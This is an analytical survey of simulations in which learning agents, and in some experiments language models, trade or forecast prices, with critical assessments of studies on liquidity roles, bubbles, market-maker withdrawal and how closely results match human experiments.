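After training, patient traders tended to buy below the mid price and sell above it, and their orders stayed in the book longer. Impatient traders more often accepted a bad price to trade at once. Patient traders thus supplied liquidity and impatient ones took it, although no rule required this.

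A trader's behaviour also depended on the rest of the population. When most traders had a similar dislike of risk, their orders varied gradually with this trait. When the researchers spread the trait evenly over the same range, more traders were extreme, and even moderate ones learned to behave like one extreme or the other.

These differences benefited the traders as a group. Their total utility fell from 1,017 to 847 when the researchers trained traders who were all equally averse to risk, and to 862 when all were equally patient. Giving all traders equally good information hardly changed the total, though the better-informed traders earned more when information differed.

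The table compares one-minute price changes in the simulations with Tokyo stock market data. A lower tail exponent means more frequent extreme moves. A clustering exponent between 0 and 1 means that periods of high volatility fade slowly.

| Market | Kurtosis | Tail exponent | Clustering exponent | Correlation of volume and volatility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokyo data | 7.79 | 2.96 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
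| Learners with different traits | 8.65 | 2.99 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Learners with identical traits | 12.89 | 3.44 | 1.05 | 0.16 |
| Traders who switch rules | 10.38 | 2.82 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Random traders | 1.19 | 3.79 | none reported | 0.04 |

Learners with different traits reproduced all four stylised facts: fat tails, a tail exponent near 3, lasting volatility clusters and higher volume when prices move more. The rule-switchers did too. They also differ in their traits, and they choose between fundamental value and trend based on recent accuracy, much like Brock and Hommes's traders. Traders therefore do not need neural networks to reproduce these four facts, although the learners came closer to the Tokyo data on three broader measures of distance.

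But the researchers had also chosen how widely the traits vary by using those three measures, which cover the distribution of returns, their extremes and the persistence of volatility. They had fitted the other models in the same way. Much of the agreement with real data therefore comes from fitting.

The reward also directly encourages part of the result. Every trader's reward falls when the price stays away from fundamental value, whether or not its own orders caused the gap. At the model's settings, a 1% gap that has lasted ten steps lowers a trader's reward for that turn about as much as losing 400 from an average starting wealth of 21,000. Prices did generally follow fundamental value, though Hashimoto and colleagues interpret this as a norm that the traders learned collectively. Another penalty applies when the order book is thin or lopsided, which gives the traders as a group a reason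 to supply liquidity. How patient and impatient traders divided this work is more convincingly emergent, since neither penalty depends on a trader's patience.

Traders keep their traits throughout a run, and Hashimoto and colleagues do not report how often individual traders switch between supplying and taking liquidity. Their results therefore show that roles can form through learning, but not that traders keep changing roles. They acknowledge that their simulation does not replace poorly adapted traders with new ones.

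### Firms that divide into groups

Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*, found that firms divided more clearly into groups. Their simulated economy has 100 firms that sell consumer goods. Up to 20 of them learn by Q-learning, and the rest follow rules of thumb, such as raising their price if they have sold out while charging less than average.

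A learning firm sees how its price compared with the average and how its output compared with demand, then adjusts its price and output. Its reward is its profit, or −100 if it goes bankrupt. When each consumer compared only two firms, a single learner produced very little and charged an extremely high price, because it could still find buyers. When consumers compared five firms, it charged slightly less than the others and sold as much as it could.

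With several learners, the outcome depended on whether they all used and updated the same table of estimated profits or each had its own. The next table shows the strategies they learned when consumers compared five firms.

| Number of learners | One shared table | Separate tables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 2 | Undercutting | Undercutting |
| 3 | Market price | Undercutting |
| From 4 | Market price | Undercutting or market price |
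| From 15 | Market price | Undercutting, market price or very high price |

Firms with separate tables earned more in total. Brusatin and colleagues attribute the undercutting by three such firms to subtle tacit coordination, but the later split does not require coordination. If several firms are already undercutting, another may earn more by doing something else, as in the minority game. Firms that share a table all respond identically to the same situation, so they cannot split in this way, and their uniform behaviour is partly a consequence of the design.

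The firms had also settled into their groups by the end of training. Over 100 training runs, the probability of a random action fell from 100% to 1%, and the researchers report that learning had fully converged. They then measured the results in 20 more runs with fixed policies. Prices still moved in these runs because an undercutting firm has to follow its rivals' prices to stay just below them.

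Even with fixed policies, the learners affected the stability of the whole economy. Total output was higher with any number of learners than with none, but output fluctuated more when the learners undercut the other firms and drove some into bankruptcy. When three or more learners shared a table and charged the market price, output fluctuated less than in an economy without learners.

### Kyle's model with restricted and flexible traders

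In *ABIDES-MARL*, Cheridito, Dupret and Wu (2025) tested whether learning traders could reproduce the known equilibrium of Albert Kyle's 1985 model. In that model, an informed trader knows what an asset is worth and others trade at random. Market makers see only the total of all orders and try to infer the value from it. The informed trader spreads out its trades, so the price approaches the value gradually.

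In the restricted version of the experiment, the traders could learn only the coefficients b and m in two formulas:

informed trader's order = b·(value − last price)

market maker's quote = last price + m·(total orders)

Suppose the asset is worth 1,000 and the price starts at 700. With b = 0.11 and m = 2.3, the informed trader buys 33 units, which raises the price by about 76. Without other orders, the gap between price and value then shrinks by about a quarter each period. The learned policies behaved similarly. The gap halved every 2.4 to 3.6 periods with 20 market makers and every 0.5 to 1.5 periods with two.

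In the flexible version, the informed trader could place any order and market makers could quote any price between half and one and a half times the asset's value. With 20 market makers and a hidden order book, the price moved towards the lower limit whether it started above or below the value. The informed trader could then buy an asset worth 1,000 for about 500. With two market makers, the price did not get stuck, but it did not gradually approach the value either. The gap between price and value in one period was almost unrelated to the gap in the next.

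Cheridito and colleagues conclude that flexible traders exploit predictable behaviour and the limits on the price. The market makers' reward may be part of the cause, because it depends on how their quotes compare with the average quote. These rewards always add up to zero, so the market makers' total reward doesn't fall when they sell an asset for half its value. In Kyle's model, by contrast, competition forces market makers to set the price at the value they infer from the orders.

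In the simulation, only the informed trader's orders connect the price to the asset's value. Under the restricted formula, these orders push the price towards the value as long as b and m are positive, and the price converges if their product is below 2, so gradual price discovery is partly built in. When the researchers replaced the informed trader with one who had to buy a fixed amount, market makers using the restricted formula quickly raised the price, even when it started above the asset's value.

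So the experiment is weak evidence that more flexible learners generally destabilise markets. But it shows that a simulation can reproduce a textbook equilibrium because its designers restricted what the traders can do.

### When training settles

Cheridito and colleagues consider training stable if separate runs produce similar prices and rewards. They stress that this similarity does not make the result a Nash equilibrium. A learning algorithm makes small changes and may never try the one that would increase its reward. It may also have little data on situations that rarely occur under the current policies.

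In one of their experiments, a trader had to buy 1,000 units over 20 periods, starting at a price of 700. In a version with restricted opponents, a visible order book and no penalty for waiting, the trader paid an average of about 1,410 per unit using the policy it had learned alongside the others. When the researchers froze the other traders' policies and retrained this one, it paid about 1,260. Buying the same amount every period would have cost about 1,220. Training had therefore left the trader with a policy it could easily have improved on.

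Like the sellers who learned to keep prices high, traders can settle away from equilibrium to their own benefit. In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, Lillo and Macrì (2026) trained two traders who each had to sell a large holding of the same asset. Every sale lowers the price for both, so at the Nash equilibrium both sell fastest at the start. The traders instead came close to the strategies that are best for them jointly. They still did better than at the Nash equilibrium when the researchers tested them at volatility levels different from those in training.

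### Traders who keep learning

Simulated economies whose agents keep evolving are still rare, according to *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, a survey by Han, Li and colleagues (2026). An older stock-market model, described in *Stock price formation* by Lussange, Bourgeois-Gironde and colleagues (2019), comes closer to having such agents. It simulated 500 traders, each with one learning algorithm for forecasting prices and another for placing orders. The traders practised for 1,000 steps, and their policies kept changing as they then traded for about ten simulated years.

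The researchers measured the distance between two traders' policies by averaging the difference in probability over every action in every situation. Suppose there is only one situation, in which one trader buys, holds or sells with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The distance is (0.3 + 0 + 0.3)/3, or 0.2.

Over time, the most successful tenth of traders came to differ more from one another than the least successful tenth did. Lussange and colleagues conclude that there are more ways to succeed than to fail. Their measure of difference gives rare situations the same weight as common ones, so traders with very different policies may still place similar orders most of the time. It also compares different traders at the same moment. One could apply the same formula to a single trader's policy at two different times to find out whether individual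 traders keep changing.

When the researchers increased the traders' learning rate, price falls of more than 20% became much more common, although volatility over a week, a month or six months hardly changed. These crashes almost disappeared when more than half of the traders placed random orders instead of using what they had learned.

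## Learning traders who exploit trend followers

A trader who knows that others follow the trend can bet that the price will return to fundamental value, or can buy before the trend followers do. In several models, buying first earns more, and traders who learn this make prices less stable. In some of these models, every trader eventually sticks to one rule, yet the price keeps moving in long runs or cycles.

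### Buying before the trend followers do

In *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) argue that adding informed speculators can increase price swings around fundamental value when less informed investors follow the trend. Speculators may then do better to buy early, since their purchases raise the price, which prompts the trend followers to buy. This challenges the usual view that informed speculators dampen price swings by trading against less informed investors.

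Suppose that news due tomorrow will raise a share's value from 100 to 110, and that tomorrow's trend followers will push the price above value by half of today's rise. Without speculators, the price stays at 100 today and rises to the correct value of 110 tomorrow. If speculators learn the news today, they buy as long as they expect a higher price tomorrow, so today's price rises until it equals tomorrow's. This happens at 120, because trend followers add half of today's rise of 20 to the value of 110. Tomorrow the speculators can sell short to the trend followers at 120 and gain when the price falls back to 110. They have pushed the price away from value and made money, which Friedman thought speculators could not do for long.

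Whether rational speculation stabilises or destabilises prices depends on the details of the market. *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2023) adds more trading dates and another signal to the model, and finds that either outcome is then possible.

### Equal volatility, unequal runs of losses

The speculators in De Long and colleagues' model understand the market from the start. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) instead studies traders who learn from their profits. They trade with an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of money and tokens and sets the price by a formula. The paper uses a common version in which the price is the ratio of money to tokens, and every trade leaves the product of the two amounts unchanged. If the pool holds $100,000 and 1,000 tokens, the price is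 $100. A buyer who pays in $1,000, or 1% of the pool's money, gets about 9.9 tokens and raises the price by about 2%, to $102.01.

Trend followers buy after a rise and sell after a fall, while a second group does the opposite. The return in each period is then

return(t) = φ·(sign of return(t−1)) + news(t)

where the sign is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall. The number φ is positive if trend followers trade more than their opponents, and negative if they trade less. News is independent from period to period and as likely to be good as bad. In the examples it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s.

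A single return has the same distribution in a market of trend followers, where φ = s, as in an equally large market of their opponents, where φ = −s. In both markets, the last return was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, so half of all returns are s plus news and the other half are −s plus news. Reversing the sign of φ only swaps the two halves. Volatility and the risk of a large loss are therefore the same in both markets. Trading volume is also the same.

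The order of the returns differs, however. Aldridge defines a stress episode as an unbroken run of returns below some threshold. With a threshold of zero, every fall counts. After a fall in the trend followers' market, the next return is −s plus news, so the price falls again unless the news is better than +s. That happens only 16% of the time, so episodes last 6.3 periods on average. In the opponents' market, the next return after a fall is +s plus news, which is positive 84% of the time, so episodes last only 1.2 periods on average.

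These figures exaggerate the difference in some respects. If only falls larger than s count as stress, episodes last 2.0 and 1.02 periods. The two markets are equally volatile only when returns are measured over a single period. Successive moves tend to add up in the first market and cancel out in the second, so volatility over two periods is almost twice as high in the first.

Anyone who looks at the order of returns can therefore tell the markets apart. Aldridge's test counts how often two successive returns have the same sign. If they do so more than half of the time, trend followers dominate. When φ is no larger than s in size, the probability of a wrong answer is at most δ after

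9·(s/φ)²·ln(1/δ)

observations. For a 5% risk of error, this is 27 observations if φ equals s, but about 2,700 if φ is a tenth of s. Aldridge also proves that no test can do the job with fewer than ½·(s/φ)²·ln(1/(4δ)) observations, or about 80 in the second case. There is a wide gap between 80 and 2,700, but both bounds grow with the square of s/φ, so halving the feedback quadruples the amount of data needed.

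### Riding the trend or leaning against it

Aldridge then adds profit-seeking traders who can choose among three rules. They can trade in the direction of the last return, trade in the opposite direction, or stay out. They close each position after one period and pay a fee for opening and closing it. The original trend followers keep trading regardless of how much they earn.

Suppose the trend followers' orders move the price by k each period. Orders within a period arrive in random sequence, so when a rider buys, on average half of this movement is still to come. If the trend continues, the rider sells halfway through the next movement and has gained k. If it reverses, the second half-movement cancels the first. News averages out, and so does the effect of the riders' own orders on the price they get. This gives

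expected profit from riding = k·q − fee

where q is the probability that the next return has the same sign as the last. A trader who leans takes the opposite position and expects −k·q − fee, which is a loss even if trading is free.

Riders also make trends last longer. Just after the price turns up, they buy to close their old positions and buy again to open new ones, which helps the rise continue. Once a trend is established, their new purchases and the sales of their old positions cancel out. The table shows Aldridge's example, with k = 0.3 and s = 1.

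| Choice of the profit-seeking traders | Probability that the direction continues | Rider's profit before the fee | Average run of falls (periods) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All stay out | 62% | 0.185 | 2.6 |
| Half ride, half stay out | 70% | 0.211 | 3.4 |
| All ride | 72% | 0.216 | 3.6 |
| Half lean, half stay out | 39% | 0.116 | 1.6 |

With a fee of 0.20, riding loses money if nobody else rides, but makes money once more than about 21% of traders ride. In simulations, a population of learners that started with 15% riders ended with under 1%, and one that started with 40% ended with 98%. Aldridge proves that learning moves the population to one extreme or the other under a broad class of rules, including replicator dynamics and a form of reinforcement learning called policy gradient. Leaning disappears in every case. If half the traders leaned, runs of falls would be much shorter, but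 each leaning trader would lose 0.116 per period plus the fee.

Once learning has tipped, each trader follows one rule and would earn less by changing it alone. The price still doesn't settle, because news keeps starting new trends and the traders' fixed rules prolong them. Freezing every trader's rule at this point would leave the price just as unstable, whereas in Brock and Hommes's stock market model, bubbles grow and burst because traders switch between rules.

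The starting point matters only for fees between 0.185 and 0.216. Below that range everyone ends up riding, and above it nobody does. This all-or-nothing outcome is probably also partly due to the assumption that all these traders are alike. If their costs differed, some might ride while others stayed out.

A more important assumption is that nothing pulls the price back to a fundamental value. A trader who leans can't wait for the price to correct itself, because the model has no such correction and every position closes after one period. Aldridge acknowledges that leaning could be profitable if traders could buy and sell the same token at an outside price. Many tokens do trade on several exchanges, so the theorem has little bearing on pools whose prices arbitrageurs keep in line with the rest of the market.

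### Market makers who leave all at once

Traders might still lean against the trend if someone paid them to. Aldridge adds competing market makers, who take the other side of some of the trend followers' orders and hold the position for one period. They end up with the same position as a trader who leans, but they earn a spread where that trader pays a fee:

expected profit per unit = spread − k·q

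In the example, if market makers absorb all of the trend followers' orders and nobody rides the trend, q falls to one half. Runs of falls then last 2.0 periods on average, as they would if a coin toss decided each price move. The market makers shorten the runs by weakening new trends, because they have no effect on established ones.

Riders make market making less profitable by raising q. Suppose the spread is 0.20 and the fee is low enough that riding is always profitable. When the amount of riding reaches 0.51, on a scale where the trend followers' own orders are 0.30, k·q reaches 0.20 and market making stops being profitable. All the market makers leave at once, and the average run of falls jumps from 3.0 to 3.4 periods. They do not return until riding drops below 0.21, because their absence makes trends more persistent and market making less profitable. This lag is called hysteresis,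 and Aldridge proves that the gap between the two riding levels, here 0.30, always equals the volume of orders the market makers could absorb.

The withdrawal is sudden, but it affects the price only modestly in this example. Even before it, runs of falling prices were longer than the 2.6 periods in a market with only trend followers, so the market makers had only partly offset the riders. Aldridge concludes that a uniform fee can drive riders out but can never make leaning worthwhile, whereas a rebate for market makers makes them less likely to leave.

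All these results are theorems, and Aldridge's simulations of the same model agree closely with the formulas. The results apply to real markets only to the extent that the model is realistic, and its trend followers look back a single period and never learn.

### Learners on recorded cryptocurrency prices

In a companion study, *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (October 2026), Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues trained neural networks to trade three cryptocurrencies, using hourly prices from March 2024 to February 2026. The traders differed in their rewards. "Rational" traders were rewarded for returns and penalized for volatility and frequent trading. Trend followers got a bonus for holding more after the price had risen and less after it had fallen. "Manipulators" got a bonus for trading often, which is only a rough stand-in for real manipulation.

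Trend followers had the most hourly losses of more than 2%, but their periods of loss were short. Manipulators had the fewest such losses, but their periods of loss lasted longest. Rational traders had the most volatile returns but the steadiest risk-adjusted returns.

Trend followers can do harm despite the short spells, because in the theoretical model their selling after price falls prolongs losses for everyone else. In these experiments, a trader can hold nothing, half or all of its maximum position and changes it one step at a time, so a trend follower who sells after every fall is out of the market after at most two hours of falling prices. Aldridge proves this for a trader who reacts to the last hour's return. The trained trend followers reacted to price changes over 4 and 24 hours, so the proof does not strictly cover them, but the same reasoning probably explains much of the pattern.

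The experiments can't show that effect, because each trader learned alone and its orders did not move the recorded prices. They are also weak evidence about the traders themselves. Aldridge and colleagues describe the findings as visual comparisons based on one training run per setup, although elsewhere they say they averaged five runs. On two of the three currencies, one version of the rational trader learned to hold nothing.

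The recorded prices show no clear sign of φ either. If successive returns were unrelated, the variance of two-hour returns would be twice that of one-hour returns. The measured variance was only 1.0% to 1.7% above this level, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hours with losses above 2% nevertheless came in runs averaging 1.09 to 1.13 hours, slightly longer than the 1.02 to 1.04 expected by chance. Aldridge and colleagues attribute this to volatility clusters, which the theoretical model leaves out.

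### One large trader and the law of price impact

Each of Aldridge's profit-seeking traders is too small to move the price alone. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) instead simulates a single large institution among 20,000 retail traders who follow the trend of the past five days. A small neural network decides the institution's orders, and an evolutionary algorithm adjusts the network to increase the value of the institution's portfolio at the end of 2,000 trading days.

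The trained institution repeatedly built up a large holding and then sold it over several months. In 20 test runs, the price went through 8 to 11 cycles of about 222 days, and the institution's average return was 37.7%. Its network did not change during these runs, so here too the price kept moving after learning had ended.

The cycles depend on how orders move the price. In this simulation, the price change is proportional to the square root of the imbalance between purchases and sales, so an imbalance 100 times as large moves the price only 10 times as much. Zhou and colleagues simplified the simulation to two equations, one for the price and one for the institution's holding. In these equations, a cycle appears through a Hopf bifurcation once the institution has enough capital. When they made the price change proportional to the imbalance itself, the bifurcation disappeared. The equations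 match the simulated price only roughly, with a correlation of 0.62.

This evidence does not justify the word "necessary" in the title, because it rules out a proportional law but not other curved laws. Zhou and colleagues also contradict themselves about how a market of retail traders alone would behave under a proportional law. In their summary, they say it would be stable under any conditions, but in their analysis, they say it would be unstable when trend following is moderately strong.

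The square-root law may also be misapplied. Researchers have measured it mainly for large orders split into many small trades, treating all the trades in an order as one. Applied separately to each day, it implies that buying 25 shares on each of four days raises the price twice as much as buying 100 in one day. Buying and selling the same number of shares can then leave the price changed, so some of the cycling could be an artefact of the formula.

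The cycles are not strong evidence that the institution exploits trend followers either. In the simplified equations, removing the retail traders reduced the price swings only from 2.27% to 2.17%. The swings come mainly from how the institution reacts to its own holding and to the price. The institution also had about 19 times the capital at which cycles first appear.

### Speculators who plan ahead

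In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) describes joint work with Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji on a market with a few informed speculators, along with trend followers and arbitrageurs with limited means. The speculators can profit by trading aggressively in the same direction, which creates a bubble, and then unwinding their positions together.

This coordination is harder to sustain than an ordinary agreement to keep prices high. Once a bubble is large, each speculator is tempted to break the plan, such as by selling before the others. If no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator who broke the plan. Dou and colleagues show mathematically that equilibria exist in which speculators coordinate despite these obstacles.

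Speculators trained by reinforcement learning were simulated to test whether they would reach such an outcome. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) explains that ordinary Q-learners only react to past results, while the planning version can better anticipate how the market will develop. After a rise in fundamental value, the planners pushed the price above the new value, then unwound their positions until the price returned to it, profiting at the expense of the trend followers. The ordinary Q-learners did not behave this way.

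The planners did not communicate, but they learned rules that depend on whether the price has crossed a threshold, so each could respond to the others through the price alone. According to Dou, they converged on these destabilising strategies when trend following was strong. As in Aldridge's model, the learning agents settle on behaviour that keeps the price unstable.

Learners can earn high joint profits without having found a clever strategy. In an earlier study by the same three researchers, reactive Q-learners traded less aggressively on their information than competitors would, which raised their profits and made prices less informative. This happened when the market had little noise or a lot of it, but not in between. With little noise, the speculators had learned that aggressive trading would provoke the others. With a lot of noise, they had given up aggressive trading after a few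 unlucky results, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity".

Goldstein argues that such simulations are quite credible guides to real markets because algorithms, unlike people in a laboratory, do not know whether they are in an experiment. This is reasonable for the algorithms, but the rest of the market is still simulated. The result that planners learn to create bubbles comes from one simulated market, and the planners need trend followers to exploit. Brock and Hommes's trend followers would start to leave after heavy losses, which might make creating bubbles less profitable. But new ones could replace them, including language models, which can also turn to trend following.

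## People and language models in the same price-forecasting experiment

Most of the traders described so far follow rules or learning methods that researchers chose. In a learning-to-forecast experiment, people make the forecasts and a computer trades on them, so researchers can observe how expectations form. Participants only read text and reply with numbers, so language models, the programs behind chatbots, can do the task too. In the same market, some models create larger bubbles than people do, while others forecast the fundamental value throughout.

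### Six forecasters and one price

Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2008), in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments*, had six people at a time play advisers to pension funds and forecast a share price over 50 periods. The participants knew that the share paid an average dividend of 3 per period and that a bank account paid 5%, so they could work out its fundamental value, 3/0.05 = 60. A computer turned their forecasts into the price:

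price(t) = (average forecast of price(t+1) + 3) / 1.05

If everyone forecasts 60 for the next period, the price today is 60. If everyone forecasts 100, it is 98.1.

Participants saw past prices, their own forecasts and their earnings. They knew that a higher forecast would make their fund buy more shares, but not the formula, the number of other forecasters or what the others predicted. The latest price they knew was two periods older than the one they had to forecast. The computer rejected forecasts above 1,000, so the price could not rise above 955. Participants discovered the forecast limit only if they tried to exceed it.

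Pay depended only on accuracy:

points = 1300 − (1300/49)·error²

A forecast error of 1 lowers the score by 27 points, an error of 5 lowers it by 663, and an error of 7 or more reduces it to zero. Unlike Brock and Hommes's fundamentalists, participants could not profit by betting against an overpriced share. When the price is 300, a forecast of 60 scores zero, even if it is based on a sound valuation.

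Five of the six human groups produced large bubbles. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) defines a bubble as a price that stays above 300 for at least three periods, and puts the average peak price across the six markets at about 790. The bubbles took about 16 periods to reach their peak and three to lose half their height. In a rational bubble, the gap between the price and fundamental value grows by 5% a period, so it would only slightly more than double in 16 periods. The human bubbles grew much faster, apparently because participants chased the trend, and members of a group tended to forecast in the same way.

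Having to forecast two periods ahead probably contributed to this. Suppose everyone expects the latest known price plus g times the latest change. Price swings around 60 then die out if g is below 1.05 and grow if it is above. A person who expects the latest change to repeat in each of the two periods has a g of 2. If everyone forecasts this way, the gap above 60 soon grows by about 80% a period.

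### When a trend confirms itself

In Heemeijer and colleagues' positive-feedback market, average forecasts affected the price just as strongly, but prices only drifted slowly around 60. Participants there forecast one period ahead, and someone who expects the latest change to repeat once has a g of 1. That is just below the threshold, which fits the slow swings in that market. The experiment involved 78 people in thirteen markets (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*).

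Trend following predicts prices well under positive feedback and badly under negative feedback. Suppose the price has just risen from 60 to 66 and everyone expects a further rise 1.3 times as large, to 73.8. The price becomes 73.1 under positive feedback, so the forecast is almost right, but 46.9 under negative feedback, so the forecast is 27 too high.

*The Heterogeneous Expectations Hypothesis* (Hommes, 2010) describes a follow-up experiment by Bao and colleagues in which the equilibrium price changed from 56 to 41 and later to 62. Under negative feedback, the price reached each new equilibrium within about six periods, although participants disagreed for about ten periods. Under positive feedback, participants agreed within three or four periods, but the price approached the new equilibrium slowly.

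Negative feedback does not always lead to a steady price, however. Hommes also describes an experiment in which people forecast prices in the very unstable cobweb market that Hommes and Lux simulated. The average price was close to equilibrium, and prices did not alternate regularly between high and low, as they would have with naive forecasts. But participants' forecasts continued to differ, and the price fluctuated irregularly until the experiment ended.

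### Four rules that compete for followers

Anufriev and Hommes (2012) tried to explain such results in *Evolution of market heuristics* with a model in which forecasters switch between simple rules. They used data from an earlier version of the share experiment, which also included computerised traders who always forecast 60. These traders' weight in the market grew as the price moved away from 60, though never to more than a quarter of the total, and no bubbles like those in the 2008 experiment appeared. The price slowly converged to 60 in two of the seven groups, kept oscillating in two others, and oscillated less and less in another two. The seventh group was hard to classify, possibly because a participant made a typing error.

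The model's four rules resemble those the researchers had estimated from participants' forecasts. The last column of the table shows each rule's forecast if the latest two prices were 50 and 54, the average of all past prices is 52, and the adaptive forecaster's previous forecast was 52.

| Rule | Forecast | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive | 0.65·latest price + 0.35·own previous forecast | 53.3 |
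| Weak trend | latest price + 0.4·latest change | 55.6 |
| Strong trend | latest price + 1.3·latest change | 59.2 |
| Anchoring | halfway between the latest price and the average of all past prices, + latest change | 57.0 |

If each rule has a quarter of the forecasters, today's price is about 56.5. The model then updates each rule's score and share:

score = −(latest error)² + 0.7·old score

share = 0.9·old share + 0.1·softmax share

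The softmax share comes from the usual switching rule, with β = 0.4. Only a tenth of the forecasters reconsider their forecasting rule in any period, so the shares change gradually. Even if everyone who reconsiders chooses the same rule, its share takes ten periods to rise from 25% to 74%.

Anufriev and Hommes reproduced all three patterns by changing only the first two prices and the initial shares of the rules. When the rules started with more equal shares, none gained much of an advantage and the price moved slowly towards 60. When the two trend rules started with 70% of forecasters between them, the price rose and began to swing. The anchoring rule, which predicts turning points better, then gained more than 70% of the forecasters and kept the swings going. When the strong trend rule alone started with 66%, the swings were large at first. The anchoring rule also took over in this case,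 but it began to lose forecasters after about 40 periods as the swings faded.

The intensity of choice β does not affect whether the price is stable near 60. All the rules are free and forecast 60 when the price is steady at 60, so a quarter of the forecasters use each rule, whatever β is. The researchers analysed a slightly simplified version of the model, in which this mix makes small deviations die out. They therefore suspect that small random shocks sustained the lasting oscillations. If only the strong trend rule and a version of the anchoring rule are available, the price cycles without any shocks once the strong trend rule's g exceeds about 1.1.

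The fit is mixed. The table shows the average squared difference between simulated and actual prices in one group of each kind. Fitting means choosing the starting prices that minimize this difference.

| Simulation | Slow convergence | Lasting swings | Fading swings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price always 60 | 18.0 | 15.2 | 22.0 |
| Best single rule, fitted | 0.51 | 4.2 | 19.8 |
| Switching model, not fitted | 0.45 | 8.6 | 29.5 |
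| Switching model, fitted | 0.31 | 7.2 | 18.7 |

In the group with fading swings, the unfitted model does worse than assuming a constant price of 60, partly because its swings gradually fall out of step with the real ones, which greatly worsens its score on this measure. On a second measure, which compares how each price depends on the two before it, the switching model clearly beats a constant 60 in all three groups. But the anchoring rule alone does even better in both groups with swings.

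The switching model's main advantage is that it covers all the groups, while the best single rule differs from group to group. This is less impressive because the researchers took the rules from the same experiments and found suitable initial shares by trial and error. Better evidence comes from other markets. Hommes reports that, with the same settings and equal initial shares, over 90% of forecasters in the model adopt the adaptive rule within 20 periods under negative feedback, while over 75% adopt the strong trend rule within 15 periods under positive feedback. The model also matches the markets in which the equilibrium price changed, though its simulations there may have used actual past prices, as they did for the share experiment.

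### Early tests with language models

del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into Heemeijer and colleagues' two markets. Six copies of a model forecast the price for 50 periods. They received nearly the same instructions as people, including a description of the feedback, and had to explain their reasoning before giving a number. The researchers varied how many of its own earlier replies each copy could reread and how random its answers were.

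When the models were given at least three of their earlier replies and their answers were fairly random, they reproduced the main difference between the markets. Prices oscillated briefly and converged quickly under negative feedback, and converged more slowly under positive feedback. The models' forecasting strategies varied less than people's. This does not mean that their markets were calmer, because forecasters who use similar strategies can all be wrong in the same direction.

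*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that language models can trade more calmly than people. In the experiment, 20 copies of one model traded a stock for 30 periods. Each copy started with four shares and 100 in cash. Each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, cash earned 5%, and the experimenters bought back each share for 14 at the end. The fundamental value of a share was therefore 14 throughout.

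In 19 markets with human traders, the average price was typically about 21 away from fundamental value, measured by root mean squared error. The distance was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o and 5.1 for GPT-3.5, the least accurate of the six models.

But some of the models did not behave like textbook traders. Henning and colleagues classified three of the six as closest to people because their prices rose above fundamental value, though much less than in human markets. Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below fundamental value before correcting upwards. When the researchers put four copies of each model into one market, prices stayed close to 14 in two runs, but a noticeable bubble formed in the third.

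The design may also have helped keep prices down. Traders knew they would receive 14 for each share at the end, whereas the forecasters in the 2008 experiment had no guaranteed final price. Traders could also profit by selling an overpriced share, while a forecaster earns nothing for predicting a fall in price too early.

### Fifteen models, three kinds of market

Saxena and colleagues repeated the 2008 experiment with 15 language models, using six copies of the same model in each market. Each copy received the original instructions, a table of past prices and its own forecasts, and its last two replies. The models' networks did not change during the experiment, so the models could adapt only by responding to this information.

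Five models formed bubbles, three kept the price at or very near 60, and seven did neither. The table shows averages for people and selected models. The last two columns include only runs with a bubble.

| Forecasters | Runs with a bubble | Average price | Highest price | Periods to reach peak | Periods to fall by half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 425 | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
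| o3-mini | 100% | 430 | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 255 | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| People | 83% | 204 | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 187 | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| o3 | 100% | 145 | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 76 | 95 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 60 | 66 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 60 | 60 | – | – |

Gemini-2.5-Flash also held the price near 60. Qwen3-32B's average price was closest to people's, but it formed bubbles about half as often and its prices peaked much lower. Saxena and colleagues consider Qwen3-14B the most similar to people overall, although its bubbles formed more than twice as fast as people's and took much longer to burst.

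The seven models in between included GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1. Their prices stayed far below bubble levels, but these models did not have rational expectations either. Depending on the model, 79% to 100% of the copies made systematic errors that a simple correction could have reduced. The average price can be misleading. For GPT-4.1 it was almost exactly 60, but the price moved around that average and 81% of the copies made biased forecasts.

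Saxena and colleagues found that bubbles came from models that had middling scores on mathematics and science tests and extrapolated trends boldly. Low-scoring models tended to make cautious or simple forecasts, while the highest-scoring models calculated the fundamental value. The researchers measured boldness by asking every model for a forecast based on the same price history, in which prices rose a little faster each period.

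Bold extrapolation often means expecting a rise to accelerate. Suppose the latest prices are 60, 66 and 74. A forecaster who expects two more rises of 8 predicts 90, while one who expects rises of 10 and then 12 predicts 96. The current price is 88.6 if everyone predicts 90 and 94.3 if everyone predicts 96. Both prices are so far above 74 that the next forecasts are likely to be even bolder.

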